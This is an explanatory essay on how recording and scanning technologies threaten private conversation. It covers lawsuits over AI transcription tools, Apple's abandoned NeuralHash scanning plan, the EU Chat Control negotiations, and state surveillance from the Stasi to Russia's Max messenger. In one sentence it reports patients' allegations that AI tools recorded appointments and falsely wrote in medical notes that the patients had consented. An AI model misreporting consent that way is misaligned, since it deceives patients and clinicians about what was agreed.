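Most states follow the 1968 federal rule of one-party consent, which lets people record any conversation they take part in. Eleven states, including California, Florida, Illinois and Pennsylvania, require all-party consent. Secretly recording a dinner conversation therefore breaks no wiretap law in New York but could be a crime in San Francisco.

These laws date from a time when the recorder was a machine that belonged to one of the speakers. AI transcription usually sends the words to another company, and courts have to decide whether that company is the user's tool or an outsider listening in. Under the California Invasion of Privacy Act, the answer can decide whether a case goes ahead. Some judges ask whether the company used the conversation for its own purposes, such as training its models, while others ask only whether it could have.

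The second test is much easier for plaintiffs to meet. Judge Susan Illston used it in August 2025 in a case about an AI system that takes telephone orders for restaurants, including Domino's (Duane Morris, *Northern District of California Allows CIPA Claims Against AI Pizza Ordering Assistant*, 2025). *AI Transcription Tools* (Charfoos, Reed and Chaskes, April 2026), a note for companies, describes another Northern California ruling that relied on it. Companies had used AI software to transcribe customer service calls and suggest replies, and the court let the callers sue because the software's maker was able to use their words. A Southern California court took the same view in November 2025 in a case against the call analytics company Invoca.

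Federal law has been less helpful to plaintiffs. In January 2026 an Illinois federal court dismissed a claim over AI transcription of calls to dental clinics. Farley and Saladrigas (2026) explain in *Recent GenAI Class Actions Build on Early Successes and Break New Ground* that the federal Wiretap Act exempts a communications provider acting in the ordinary course of its business. The provider, RingCentral, sold itself as an AI-powered telephone service, so the judge treated transcription as part of the service. On that reasoning, a company that advertises its AI has a better defence than one that adds it quietly for some other purpose.

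The lawsuit against Otter is the most important so far about recording meetings. The plaintiffs, who sued in 2025, say its assistant recorded people without their consent and the company used their words to train its models. Otter replied that it only provides a service to the account holder. In August 2026 Judge Eumi Lee let the main claims proceed, under federal and California wiretapping law and Illinois' law on biometric data such as voiceprints. She dismissed the computer-hacking claims and several narrower privacy claims but allowed the plaintiffs to rewrite them, according to MLex's *US judge allows core privacy claims against Otter.ai to proceed* (2026).

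The judge decided only that the plaintiffs' account, if true, would support their claims, as Baird Holm's *Core Privacy Claims Against AI Note Taking Platform Survive Dismissal* (2026) explains. Nobody has yet proved what Otter did with the recordings, so Clifford Chance, a law firm, went too far in describing the ruling as a finding that Otter had acted as an eavesdropper.

The federal one-party rule does not apply if the purpose of the recording is to commit a separate crime or civil wrong. Bleicher and Landis (2026), in *The Call is Coming from Inside the AI as Wiretap Claims Multiply*, report that the plaintiff suing Granola relies on this exception, arguing that the company's violations of California law cancel the user's consent. If courts agree, a company that breaks one state's all-party rule could face federal claims as well. But the wrong has to be separate from the recording, so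 recording without permission probably would not count, though using the words to train a model might.

Most of these rulings concern whether a lawsuit may continue, and some lawsuits have stopped early. In July 2026 a judge dismissed a case over claims that Google's Gemini AI read users' emails, chats and meetings, because the plaintiffs could not identify any personal information it had read. They have since filed an amended complaint.

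Even a strict consent law may change little if consent is easy to obtain. California accepts implied consent, so a person who hears that a call is being recorded and stays on the line may have agreed. Tsai quotes a man whose health savings provider announced that AI might transcribe his call and offered no way to refuse. A woman suing over a Chipotle restaurant's AI telephone agent argues that such warnings are not enough. She heard that the call would be recorded, but nobody told her that another company, SoundHound, would receive it and use it to improve its own AI. In two other California cases, patients say that AI tools recorded their appointments without permission and then wrote in the medical notes that the patients had agreed.

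Apple's watch raises a different legal question, because the company denies that the watch records. A blogger who writes as Dr. Drang pointed out in *New Apple Watches have ears* (2026) that a transcript is a kind of record, and that Apple designed its protections for the watch's owner rather than for people nearby. Weinstein (2026), in *Legal status of Apple's new watch audio "collection" feature looks problematic*, noted that all-party consent laws usually forbid eavesdropping as well as recording, so avoiding a stored recording may not satisfy them. California was considering legislation specifically on wearable devices when Apple announced the watch.

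### From Google Glass to the watch

Google learned in 2013 that people dislike facing a recording device. That year it began selling Google Glass, a pair of glasses with a small camera and screen, to early users for $1,500. A Seattle bar banned the glasses before they were widely available. People called wearers "Glassholes", and in 2014 Google advised users not to be one. It stopped selling Glass to the public in January 2015 but sold a version for workplaces until 2023.

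Glass is weak evidence that social norms can stop a surveillance technology, though writers often cite it as proof. It was expensive, its battery ran down quickly, and it did little that a phone could not, so it would probably have sold badly even if bars had allowed it. Meta's glasses cost much less and look like ordinary sunglasses, and more than 7 million pairs sold in 2025, even though strangers had the same reasons to object to them.

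People still object. Some of the commentators Tsai quotes mention abuse aimed at people wearing Meta's glasses, and expect watch owners to face the same. In the autumn of 2025, New Yorkers scrawled over subway advertisements for Friend, an AI pendant that listens throughout its wearer's day. Tech Brew's *The always-on-the-record era* describes people who say in their Zoom display names that they refuse to be recorded. PYMNTS's *The Meeting Bot Nobody Invited Is Now Exhibit A* (2026) cites a New York Times report that company lawyers have begun removing AI note-takers before meetings start. The lawyers have the most practical effect, because they can set a rule for a whole company. They mainly want to protect the employer from transcripts being used as evidence, and protect its staff only incidentally.

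These objections work best against devices that people can see. Someone can remove a bot from a list of participants, and a guest can ask a friend to take off their glasses. But a watch looks the same whether or not Siri Recap is on, and Granola attracts no attention. Objections to visible recorders may therefore push users towards hidden ones.

The blogger John Gruber considers recording by personal devices inevitable, and would rather have Apple set a careful example than leave it to companies that store everything. That is reasonable if recording is inevitable, but Apple's example could help make it inevitable by making ambient listening seem normal. James Xander, whom Tsai also quotes, argues that people will behave differently around the watch even if nobody abuses it, because they cannot tell whether it is listening. Harry Kalven predicted much the same in 1967.

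The evidence does not support the claim that AI recorders have ended private conversation by default, if it describes the whole population today. It may be true of some circles in San Francisco, but a handful of interviews cannot establish that. As a forecast, the claim can't be scored yet because it has no date or test. One testable version is that by the end of 2030, most American adults will have at least one conversation a month, outside work, in which someone else uses a device to transcribe them without asking.

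## What became of client-side scanning?

Client-side scanning checks content on the user's own device, so end-to-end encryption does not prevent it. Unlike an AI note-taker, which someone in the conversation must switch on, it needs no participant's agreement. Apple announced a plan to use it in 2021, and in 2022 the European Commission proposed a law that could have forced encrypted messengers to adopt it. Campaigners warned that private messaging would end. Apple has since dropped its plan, and in early December 2026 European negotiators were still arguing about a much weaker law.

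### How Apple's plan worked

In August 2021 Apple announced that American iPhones would check photographs being uploaded to iCloud against known images of child sexual abuse. A program called NeuralHash would turn each photograph into a 96-bit fingerprint, designed so that a resized or recoloured copy would get the same fingerprint and a different photograph would not. The phone would compare this with a list of fingerprints of images that child-protection groups had confirmed as abuse. The main supplier was the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which collects reports of such images in the United States. Apple scrambled the list so that nobody could read it off a phone.

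The phone would then attach an encrypted "safety voucher", containing a small copy of the picture, to each upload. Apple could open the vouchers for matching pictures only after an account had reached 30 matches, a limit enforced by the encryption itself. Two points determine a straight line, three determine a parabola, and thirty determine a curve of degree 29. Each matching voucher gave Apple one point on such a curve, and the key to the vouchers was the height at which the curve crossed the vertical axis. Apple could calculate the key from 30 points but would learn nothing about it from 29. Once Apple had the key, an employee would look at the small copies. If they showed abuse, Apple would close the account and report it to NCMEC, which passes reports to the police.

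Apple put the chance of wrongly flagging any given account at less than one in a trillion per year. In one test, NeuralHash made three false matches in 100 million ordinary photographs, but Apple cautiously assumed a rate of one in a million when it set the threshold for flagging an account. At that rate, someone who uploaded 100,000 photographs a year would average one false match per decade. Apple's estimate treated false matches as independent, but people take bursts of nearly identical pictures, so the true risk could have been higher.

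### The objections

Fourteen security researchers, including Matt Blaze, Whitfield Diffie and Susan Landau, argued against client-side scanning in *Bugs in our Pockets* (2021). They said that a wiretap requires a suspect and usually a judge's approval, while client-side scanning searches everyone. *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026), an article by the anoni.net community, summarises their view that client-side scanning is bulk interception spread across every device.

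They also worried about what else the software could look for. A fingerprint can be made from any picture, including a protest poster, and the phone's owner cannot read the list of fingerprints. Apple replied that it would refuse government demands to add other material, and that it would use only fingerprints supplied by organisations in at least two countries. Apple could change these policies, or a government could override them. The secret British order over iCloud four years later made this objection look stronger than it had in 2021, because it showed that a democratic government was willing to make such demands of Apple in secret.

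Code that runs on a phone is also open to attack. Within two weeks of the announcement, programmers had extracted a version of NeuralHash from Apple's software and made two different pictures with the same fingerprint. An attacker could use such pictures to get an innocent person flagged, or alter illegal pictures to avoid a match. Apple replied that this version was not final and that a separate, secret check on its servers would catch false matches.

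Offenders could avoid the system more simply by turning off iCloud Photos. To close that gap, Apple would have had to scan every picture on the phone, as critics feared it eventually would. That would have been much more intrusive than the plan Apple described.

### The case for scanning

Child-protection groups emphasize that an image of abuse harms the victim again each time somebody shares it. Matching can find copies of that image without anyone looking at other people's pictures. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds and removes such material, argued in November 2025 that the technology works, is already in use and protects privacy.

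The problem is also growing. *Policymakers can protect children without breaking the internet* (2026), from the technology industry association ACT, reports that 2025 was the IWF's worst year on record and that AI-generated abuse videos rose by more than 26,000 percent. The IWF must have found very few such videos the year before for the increase to be that large, so the percentage reflects how new they are more than their share of the total.

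Apple's critics on this side could also point to its own record. In 2023 it sent NCMEC 267 reports, while Google sent about 1.5 million and Facebook almost 18 million. The difference mostly reflects how hard each company looks. But the number of reports is a poor measure of the number of offenders, since Meta once found that copies of six videos made up more than half of what it had reported over two months. WhatsApp, which cannot read its users' messages, still sent about 1.4 million reports in 2023, based on user complaints and unencrypted material such as profile pictures. Companies can therefore still find some abuse on encrypted services, though less than they could without encryption.

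Apple paused the plan on 3 September 2021, four weeks after announcing it, and cited feedback from customers, researchers and advocacy groups. It abandoned the plan in December 2022, on the same day it announced the stronger iCloud encryption that Britain later objected to. In 2023 an Apple executive told a child-safety group that scanning for one kind of content could lead to bulk surveillance, as the researchers had argued. Some victims saw the withdrawal as a broken promise. In December 2024 a woman whose abuse had been photographed when she was a small child sued Apple for dropping the system, on behalf of a group that her lawyers estimated at up to 2,680 people.

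Apple kept another form of client-side scanning, called Communication Safety, which checks pictures on children's phones for nudity and blurs any it finds, with a warning. It does not report matches to Apple or the police, so the conversation stays private.

### The arithmetic of false alarms

The value of any scanning system depends heavily on how rare the illegal material is. Suppose a service carries *N* images a day and a share *p* of them is illegal. The software flags a share *d* of the illegal images, its detection rate, and a share *f* of the legal ones, its false-positive rate. Then:

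- correct flags = *N* × *p* × *d*
- wrong flags = *N* × (1 − *p*) × *f*
- share of flags that are correct = *p* × *d* / (*p* × *d* + (1 − *p*) × *f*)

If a service carries a billion images a day and one in a million is illegal, 1,000 of them are illegal. Software that detects 90 percent of illegal images and wrongly flags 1 in 10,000 legal ones would find 900 of the illegal images and also flag about 100,000 legal ones. Fewer than one flag in a hundred would be correct, even though the software is right about 99.99 percent of legal images.

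The last formula doesn't include the size of the service, so a small messenger with the same software and the same kind of users would have the same problem. For even half of the flags to be correct, the false-positive rate would have to fall to slightly under one in a million. The table gives variations on the example, all with a detection rate of 90 percent.

| What the software searches | Share illegal | False-positive rate | Correct flags a day | Wrong flags a day | Share of flags correct |
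|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A billion images from everyone | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 900 | about 100,000 | 0.9% |
| The same, at the rate in Apple's test | 1 in 1,000,000 | 3 in 100 million | 900 | about 30 | 97% |
| 100,000 images from suspects | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 90 | about 10 | 90% |

Supporters and opponents can therefore both be calculating correctly. Supporters usually have in mind matching known images, which very rarely produces false positives, while opponents usually have in mind software that makes mistakes more often. Searching only suspects makes mediocre software usable, because illegal images are more common in their accounts. In this example, however, it finds only 90 illegal images, while searching everyone finds 900.

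### Known images, new images and grooming

Fingerprint matching can only find copies of images already on the list. To find new ones, a company needs a classifier, a program trained on examples to score how closely each picture resembles an abuse image. Detecting grooming, in which an adult approaches a child online to abuse them, requires software that analyzes the text of a conversation. Both kinds of software can make mistakes because a picture or message may not contain the context needed to judge it. A parent's photograph of a child in the bath can resemble an abuse image, and a teenager's messages to an older cousin can look like grooming.

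*The New York Times* described such a mistake in 2022. A father in San Francisco had photographed his toddler's swollen groin for a doctor, and the pictures were backed up to Google, whose software flagged them. Google closed his account and reported him. The police cleared him, but Google didn't restore the account. A wrong flag also harms privacy, because strangers may look at an innocent picture that the family meant only for a doctor.

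When the Commission proposed its law in 2022, it cited a Microsoft figure that 88 of every 100 conversations flagged by the company's grooming-detection software deserved a report. By the formula, if one conversation in a million were grooming and the software caught 90 percent of them, it could wrongly flag only about one ordinary conversation in eight million to reach that figure. More likely, Microsoft's figure came from conversations in which grooming was much more common than it is in ordinary messages.

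Real reports are correct far more often than the 0.9 percent in the illustration, largely because many of them come from matching. Germany's federal police received about 205,000 reports through NCMEC in 2024 and judged that almost half described nothing criminal under German law. Some of those images may have been illegal elsewhere, so not all of the reports were necessarily software errors. Better figures should come soon, because from 1 February 2027 companies that scan messages in the EU must publish their hits, error rates and false positives, according to *Chat Control 2* (Alexandersson, 2026), written for a Swedish campaign site.

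### The European proposal

Companies had been scanning unencrypted messages for years before the EU proposed to make it compulsory. Microsoft and the computer scientist Hany Farid developed PhotoDNA, an image-fingerprinting program, in 2009, and Facebook and Google were soon using it or something similar. American law requires companies to report child sexual abuse images they find but does not require them to look for them.

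In December 2020 a change in EU law extended the confidentiality rules for telephone calls to online messages, which left voluntary scanning without a legal basis. Facebook stopped scanning its European messages, and NCMEC counted 58 percent fewer reports from the EU over the next 18 weeks. In July 2021 the EU adopted a temporary exception, which opponents call "Chat Control 1.0".

The Commission proposed the permanent law, or "Chat Control 2.0", on 11 May 2022 to replace the temporary one (Council of the EU, *Rules to prevent and combat child sexual abuse*, 2025). Under the proposal, a court or an independent authority could order a service, including an end-to-end encrypted one, to search for known and new images of child sexual abuse and for grooming. For encrypted services, this meant client-side scanning, according to Rudl's article *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen*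 (2026) on the German news site netzpolitik.org.

The European Parliament rejected this in November 2023. Its version protected end-to-end encryption and allowed scanning orders only as a last resort, for a limited time and with a judge's approval. The member states, which negotiate through the Council, took two more years to agree. In November 2025 the Council dropped compulsory scanning and asked instead to make voluntary scanning permanent. Its text would also require companies to assess how criminals might misuse their services (CADE, *Council agrees on negotiating position for EU rules*). Patrick Breyer, a former member of the Parliament for the Pirate Party and the best-known campaigner against the law, called this version a "Trojan Horse" for mass surveillance (Euronews, 2025).

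### The rules lapse and return

The two institutions had now swapped positions in one respect. The Council wanted to let companies scan everybody, and the Parliament wanted to let judges order the scanning of suspects. While they argued, the temporary exception was running out.

In March 2026 the European Parliament considered extending the exception. Members first tried to limit the searches so that companies could look for new images or grooming only after a concrete report, according to the Parliament's summary of their amendments. On 26 March they rejected the whole extension by 311 votes to 228, as the Parliament's *Extension of the temporary derogation from the ePrivacy Directive* (2026) records. The same day, the head of Europol, the EU's police agency, expressed grave concern about the effect on investigations, Agence Europe reported in *Europol fears a sharp slowdown in investigations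 into online child sexual abuse*. The exception lapsed on 3 April.

The fall in reports in 2020 suggests that Europol had reason to worry, at least about the number of leads. But it doesn't show how many investigations Europe lost, because many reports concern copies of the same images and a large share never lead to an investigation.

In the summer Roberta Metsola, the Parliament's president, asked the Council to revive the exception, a step diplomats described to Politico as "without precedent". The Council sent the text back for a second reading, at which the Parliament can stop a law only if 361 members, a majority of all seats, vote against it. On 9 July, 314 members voted to reject the text, 276 voted to keep it and 17 abstained. It passed because the votes against it fell short of 361. *EU Parliament greenlights Chat Control 1.0* (Breyer, 2026) reports these figures and adds that an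 amendment to limit scanning to suspects failed for the same reason, with 322 votes in favour and 255 against.

One important amendment did reach the threshold. It excluded end-to-end encrypted messages, as CADE's *EU extends interim rules for voluntary detection of online child sexual abuse* (2026) confirms. Breyer called this symbolic because companies do not scan those messages anyway. It matters a little more than that, because without it a company could have argued that the exception also covered scanning on the phone. The law, Regulation 2026/1881, took its final form on 24 July and runs until 3 April 2028.

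### The talks in December 2026

The permanent law is still unfinished. *No final deal on EU child abuse draft law* (Tar, 2026) reports that by the end of June, negotiators had settled almost everything except scanning. They had provisionally agreed to leave encrypted content out. They met again on 29 September but did not agree on private chats. The Irish government, which chairs the Council until the end of the year, had no mandate to accept the Parliament's plan for targeted orders.

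A German diplomatic cable of 18 November, which netzpolitik.org published, shows how far apart the governments and the Parliament were. At least nine governments wanted companies to be free to search for known images, new images and grooming, and France and Hungary treated including grooming as non-negotiable. The Parliament wanted searches of specific users, approved in advance and limited to known images. France considered excluding encrypted content a concession the governments had already made. Spain's representative said civil society groups had found more than 1,000 abuse videos on TikTok. That is a reason for TikTok to search harder, but weak evidence for scanning private messages, because most TikTok videos are public.

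The exclusion of encrypted content then came into doubt. A leaked Irish proposal drops the explicit protection for end-to-end encryption from the rules on voluntary scanning, according to Reuter (2026) in *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung*. The German Bar Association warned that this could allow client-side scanning. Scanning would still be voluntary, so Signal could refuse, but a company that wanted to scan its users' phones would have a stronger legal case. On 1 December, Breyer (2026) reported in *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate* that nearly 600 scientists had urged the EU to abandon untargeted scanning.

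The member states' ambassadors met on 2 December to consider a new mandate, and the next round of negotiations is due on 8 December. Reuter considered a deal by then far from certain. Negotiators were also discussing a package that would combine voluntary scanning of everyone with orders against suspects. Critics pointed out that this would give the Council what it wanted and more. If the talks fail, the temporary rules remain in force until April 2028. Alexandersson, citing a source in Brussels, reports that Lithuania, which takes over the chair in January, has told other governments it does not plan to spend energy on the law.

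### The British power

Britain already has a law that could require scanning, which the EU has so far refused to mandate. Under section 121 of the Online Safety Act 2023, the regulator Ofcom can order a service to use approved technology to find child abuse material, including in private messages. Ofcom must first get an expert's report, warn the company and decide that the order is proportionate. Companies that disobey risk fines of up to 10 percent of their worldwide revenue.

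Signal and WhatsApp said they would rather lose their British users than weaken their encryption. In September 2023, shortly before the bill passed, a minister told the House of Lords that Ofcom could issue an order only if suitable technology existed and met minimum standards of accuracy. Newspapers reported this as a retreat, but the government left the power in the bill. Ofcom began consulting on the accuracy standards in December 2024 and has not used the power.

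The minister's condition is harder to meet than it sounds. If illegal images are as rare as in the illustration above, software that wrongly flags one legal image in 10,000 would be far too inaccurate to search everyone's messages. Software that matches known images might meet the condition, but it would still have to run on the user's phone, and the objections about secret lists would remain.

### Grading the warnings

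Opponents of the 2022 proposal forecast that the EU would have every private message scanned. *EU Council Approves New “Chat Control” Mandate* (Tsai, 2025) links to a headline on the campaign site Reclaim The Net that described Europe as moving "toward ending private communication". The warning fairly described what the Commission's text would mean for encrypted services, though even that text required an order for each service. The forecast has come true only in that the scanning technology has been developed. Apple had built most of a working system by 2021, but no company in Europe has had to scan encrypted messages, and the Parliament and the governments have both rejected requiring this. This assessment is provisional while the talks continue.

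Google, LinkedIn, Meta, Microsoft and the social app Yubo voluntarily scan unencrypted content in the EU. Some of this scanning began more than a decade before the warnings, so it can't count as fulfilling them. It still matters, because software on these services can check pictures from every user, including those not suspected of anything, although a person at the company sees only some of the pictures it flags. The share of conversations that can be scanned also depends on the companies' choices, such as Meta's decisions to encrypt Messenger and to drop optional encryption from Instagram.

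*Bugs in our Pockets* predicted that scanning for abuse images would grow into scanning for other things. That prediction can't be tested yet, because no government or company has deployed the kind of system the paper described, partly as a result of warnings like this one. Apple paused its plan within a month of the objections and later made one of them itself, so this is one of the clearer cases of a forecast helping to prevent what it predicted. The European case is less clear, because governments such as Germany's also had legal and political reasons to resist, and the law that would settle the matter is still under negotiation.

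## Where did the forecasts come true?

No European government has yet forced a company to scan encrypted messages. But elsewhere, states and companies can already access much of what a population says by phone or writes in messages. The NSA, for example, recorded every mobile call in the Bahamas. In the five cases below, the listeners could also arrest, detain or punish people for what they said.

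### East Germany

East Germany's Ministry for State Security, or Stasi, is the usual example of a state agency that listened to everyone. BStU, the archive that keeps its files, counts 91,015 full-time staff and 189,000 informants by 1988, and calls this "total surveillance". DW's *Citizen Spies* (2008) reported the research behind the informant figure, which replaced an earlier estimate of 174,000. There was one staff member or informant for every 57 people in a country of 16 million.

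The Stasi's Department 26, which tapped lines and planted bugs, had about 1,000 staff, according to Schmole's *Abhören, Beobachten, Verwanzen und Markieren*. By the late 1980s it could run almost 20,000 taps at once in East Berlin alone, a city of about 1.3 million. In the whole United States, at most about 220 court-ordered taps were running on a typical day in 2025. From March 1980 the Stasi could order taps without a judge's approval. It soon erased the tapes, so many victims have never been able to prove that anyone listened.

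According to the department's own statistics, its office in Karl-Marx-Stadt, now Chemnitz, tapped 444,000 calls in the first nine months of 1989, or about one for every four of the district's roughly 1.8 million residents. In the same period the Leipzig office tapped 248,325, far more than in the whole of 1985, and the Rostock office tapped only 6,030. Listeners transcribed about 6 percent of the Leipzig calls and 2 percent of those in Karl-Marx-Stadt.

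The Stasi's surveillance department was short of staff and equipment. According to Stasi-Mediathek, the Stasi archive's online collection, the department could not keep up with its orders inside East Germany in the early 1980s, and in 1983 it handed its work against the West to another department. Bugging a home also required officers to go there. Five officers went to prepare a single East Berlin flat in April 1983, and two of them later reported that their colleagues had taken a video game and some electronic parts.

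Most homes also had no telephone to tap. When the Berlin Wall fell, 1.3 million applications for a line were pending, many for ten years or more. "Total surveillance" therefore fairly describes the Stasi's ambition and what it could do to a chosen dissident, but it overstates how many conversations the Stasi heard. Most East Germans had more to fear from a colleague or neighbour who might report them than from a wiretap.

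### Xinjiang and WeChat

In Xinjiang, the region of western China where most Uyghurs live, police searched the contents of people's phones. From 2017 they told residents of Ürümqi, the regional capital, to install an app called Jingwang Weishi. It compared digital fingerprints of the phone's files with a list chosen by police and told the owner to delete any that matched. This method is called client-side scanning, and Apple proposed using it four years later.

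In 2023, Human Rights Watch analysed a leaked police database and found that police in Ürümqi, a city of about 3.5 million people, had searched 1.2 million phones almost 11 million times in nine months of 2017 and 2018. About 1,400 of the phones, fewer than one in 800, contained files on a police list. More than half of those files were ordinary religious material, such as readings from the Quran.

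According to Human Rights Watch, the authorities also sent more than a million officials to stay with families, mostly Muslim ones, for at least five days every two months. The officials asked about religious practice and political views and reported the answers.

In one week in June 2017, a data system flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang as suspicious, according to a police bulletin that the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published in 2019. Officials sent 15,683 of them to the camps that China calls education and training centres. China says its measures were lawful and aimed at terrorism.

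This evidence is strong because leaked files, technical analysis of the apps and the accounts of people who left the region all agree. But most of it describes 2016 to 2019. Independent reporters cannot work freely in the region, so outsiders know much less about how closely police monitor conversations there now.

Across the rest of China, most people write to each other on WeChat, which has about 1.4 billion users. Its owner, Tencent, can read the messages because the app has no end-to-end encryption. In 2020 Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, sent new files with politically sensitive content between accounts registered outside China to test whether WeChat examined those too. WeChat then blocked the same files for accounts registered in China, which meant that its software had already examined them.

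China's constitution protects the privacy of correspondence but allows police and prosecutors to inspect it for state security or criminal investigations, and no independent court can stop them. So software checks the messages of most of the population, and nobody outside the messaging company and the government knows how many of those messages are read by a person.

### Russia's state-backed messenger

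Russian telephone and internet companies must install equipment, known as SORM, that connects their networks directly to the FSB, the security service. Officers need a court order to listen but do not have to show it to the company, so the company cannot refuse an unlawful tap. In *Roman Zakharov v. Russia* (2015), the European Court of Human Rights held that this arrangement violated the right to private life. Russia left the court's jurisdiction in 2022.

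SORM, Russia's state surveillance system, cannot read end-to-end encrypted messages, such as those tens of millions of Russians sent on WhatsApp. Russia blocked Signal in 2024 and WhatsApp in February 2026, and began blocking Telegram on a large scale in March. Since September 2025, every smartphone and tablet sold in Russia has had to come with Max, a messenger made by the social media company VK. People increasingly need Max for government services, including enrolling a child in school. Mobile companies have also agreed not to charge for the data it uses, according to The Moscow Times' *Russian Mobile Carriers Waive Data Fees for State-Backed Max Messenger* (2026).

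The best evidence about the app is InterSecLab's *The Max Messenger* (2026). The digital security lab spent nine weeks capturing messages inside the Android version just before the app encrypted them for sending. It found no end-to-end encryption, so every message is readable on VK's servers. Meduza's *Russia's state-backed messaging app Max can secretly change how it surveils* (2026) explains that Max's "secret chats" only delete messages after a set time. VK can also switch features on for one account without an update or any visible change. In theory, it could monitor one user more closely than another without either being able to tell.

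InterSecLab collected no evidence that VK or the Russian state had used any of these features against a particular person. Its findings therefore show what the features can do, but not how often they are used.

The number of people exposed is large but disputed. Проскура (2026), in *Max обошел Telegram по охватам и стал самым популярным мессенджером в России*, cites the research company Mediascope's finding that 86.2 million people aged 12 and over, about three in five Russians, opened Max in June 2026. By October the company behind Max reported more than 90 million daily users and 1.9 billion messages a day, figures that Белкин (2026) repeated on a state news site in *Мессенджер MAX установил очередной рекорд*. Mediascope's count is the safer guide, because the company's totals seem to include users abroad and daily users should be fewer than monthly ones.

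Many Russians have also kept their old apps. WhatsApp still had 57.9 million monthly users on Android phones in September 2026, down from 82 million a year earlier, according to CNews' *Впервые с начала блокировок число российских пользователей WhatsApp рвануло вверх* (2026). The same analysts put Telegram at 114 million, which is hard to reconcile with Mediascope's finding that Max had overtaken it in June. Even so, both counts suggest blocking has not driven everyone away. Telegram offers only partial protection, since its ordinary chats are not end-to-end encrypted either.

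### The archive of Palestinian calls

In August 2025 the Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that Unit 8200, the Israeli army's signals intelligence unit, was storing recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud service, Azure. Before it used Azure, the unit could store the calls of tens of thousands of suspects, according to +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians*. It now aimed to store "a million calls an hour". That would be more than four calls a day for each of the roughly 5.5 million Palestinians in the West Bank and Gaza, so the unit evidently meant to record everyone.

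The reporters relied on leaked Microsoft documents and 11 unnamed sources from Microsoft and Israeli intelligence. The documents suggested that the company held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data in the Netherlands, which the Guardian equated with about 200 million hours of audio. That conversion is weak because nobody could tell how much of the data was audio or belonged to Unit 8200. It also works out to about 57 megabytes per hour of speech, although an hour-long phone call can fit into a tenth of that.

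Intelligence sources said the army had used the archive to plan airstrikes in Gaza and to support arrests in the West Bank. One officer said that when the army wanted to arrest someone but lacked a good enough reason, the archive "is where they find the excuse". Others said the archive had saved Israeli lives by revealing planned attacks. Both accounts could be true, because an archive of everyone's calls holds evidence of real plots and something compromising about nearly anybody.

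Microsoft (2025) announced a formal review on 15 August, noting that its terms of service prohibit storing calls obtained through mass surveillance of civilians. In September its president, Smith, told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had found evidence supporting "elements" of the Guardian's report and had disabled some of the unit's storage and AI services. Microsoft reviewed only its own business records, not the stored files, so it confirmed the use of storage in the Netherlands and AI services but not what the recordings contained. Its findings contradict the Israeli army's earlier denial that Microsoft stored or processed any data for it.

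Losing Azure did not end the programme. In a follow-up for the Guardian, Davies and Abraham (2025, *Israel/OPT*) reported that Unit 8200 had apparently moved the archive within days and planned to use Amazon's cloud. If a company refuses to host such an archive, an army with money can usually find another host.

Palestinians have little legal protection against Israeli surveillance. In 2014, 43 reservists from Israel's Unit 8200 refused to serve in operations against Palestinians. They wrote that intelligence work against Palestinians, whether or not those targeted had any connection to violence, lacked the oversight that protects Israeli citizens.

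### Recorded calls in American prisons

Prisons and jails in the United States hold nearly two million people and record almost all of their telephone calls. Private companies such as Securus and ViaPath run the phones, and prison staff, police and prosecutors can listen. A message at the start of the call warns both parties, and courts generally treat staying on the line as consent. A mother or partner who has committed no crime can avoid being recorded only by hanging up.

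Prisoners' calls to lawyers are supposed to be exempt from recording. In 2015 The Intercept obtained records of more than 70 million calls, with links to the recordings, that a hacker had taken from Securus. It found at least 14,000 calls to lawyers among them. Some of these may not have been confidential, but the leak showed that the exemption depended on companies and prisons applying it correctly.

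For decades, nobody listened to most recordings of prison calls. In December 2025, MIT Technology Review reported that the prison phone company Securus had trained an AI model on seven years of calls from Texas prisons and was testing tools that searched conversations for signs of planned crimes. Two months earlier, federal regulators had allowed such companies to recover more of their security costs through call charges, so prisoners and their families may pay for the software that monitors them.

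The recording of prisoners' phone calls is the best documented of the five cases because prisons do it openly. It is also the easiest to defend, since prisoners have used telephones to arrange killings and threaten witnesses. But prisons record every caller because that is simpler than picking out the dangerous ones, and many people in jail are still awaiting trial.

### What the speakers had in common

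The listeners used a range of methods, from informants and cassette recorders to phone apps and cloud storage, but in each case they controlled the communication channel or could command whoever did. The East German state owned the post office, and more than a thousand postal employees may have worked secretly for the Stasi. VK and Tencent answer to their governments, and a prison chooses its telephone company.

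The speakers also could not rely on a court to stop the listening. American prisoners can sue over it but rarely win. The speakers also had few private alternatives, often because the listener had removed them. Max does not send messages while the phone is using a VPN, software that hides which sites and services a person connects to. Вечерняя Казань's *В Минцифры Татарстана связали популярность «Макса» с запретом мессенджеров* (2026) quotes a deputy minister in Tatarstan, who conceded that Max's growth resulted from restrictions but added that people would not use an inconvenient app in such numbers. Israel has long limited Gaza's mobile networks to second-generation service, which is too slow for reliable encrypted calls.

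The five cases were chosen because the listening was extensive, so they cannot prove that these conditions caused it. Other places may share all three conditions and have no such system, or have one that nobody has exposed. The Bahamas is a partial exception, since Bahamians could use other channels but did not know they needed to. The conditions are most useful as warning signs, and a government can create them within about two years, as Russia's did.

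The grades below apply to the forecast that technology would expose most of a population's calls or messages to a listener they did not choose.

| Population | Grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| East Germans, 1989 | Came true only as capability | Taps reached a small share of calls, and most homes had no telephone |
| Uyghurs in Xinjiang, from 2017 | Came true in some places | Police searched phones in bulk and officials stayed in homes |
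| WeChat users in China | Came true in some places | The company can read every message, and software checks them |
| Russians, 2026 | Came true only as capability | Max is open to VK, but many people still use other apps |
| Palestinians in the West Bank and Gaza | Came true in some places | Recording reached millions, though its exact coverage is unknown |
| People in American prisons and jails | Came true in some places | Almost all telephone calls except those to lawyers |

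The Stasi has a low grade because the table measures only what technology exposed. A forecast that East Germans would be afraid to speak freely would score higher.

### Did people talk less freely?

Researchers looking for a chilling effect have mostly measured things other than conversations. In a 2016 paper, the legal scholar Jonathon Penney tracked monthly views of 48 Wikipedia articles on subjects linked to terrorism, such as "dirty bomb" and "car bomb", from January 2012 to August 2014. After Edward Snowden's disclosures in June 2013, views fell by 20 to 30 percent, depending on the method, and the earlier upward trend turned downward. Articles on less sensitive subjects showed no comparable fall.

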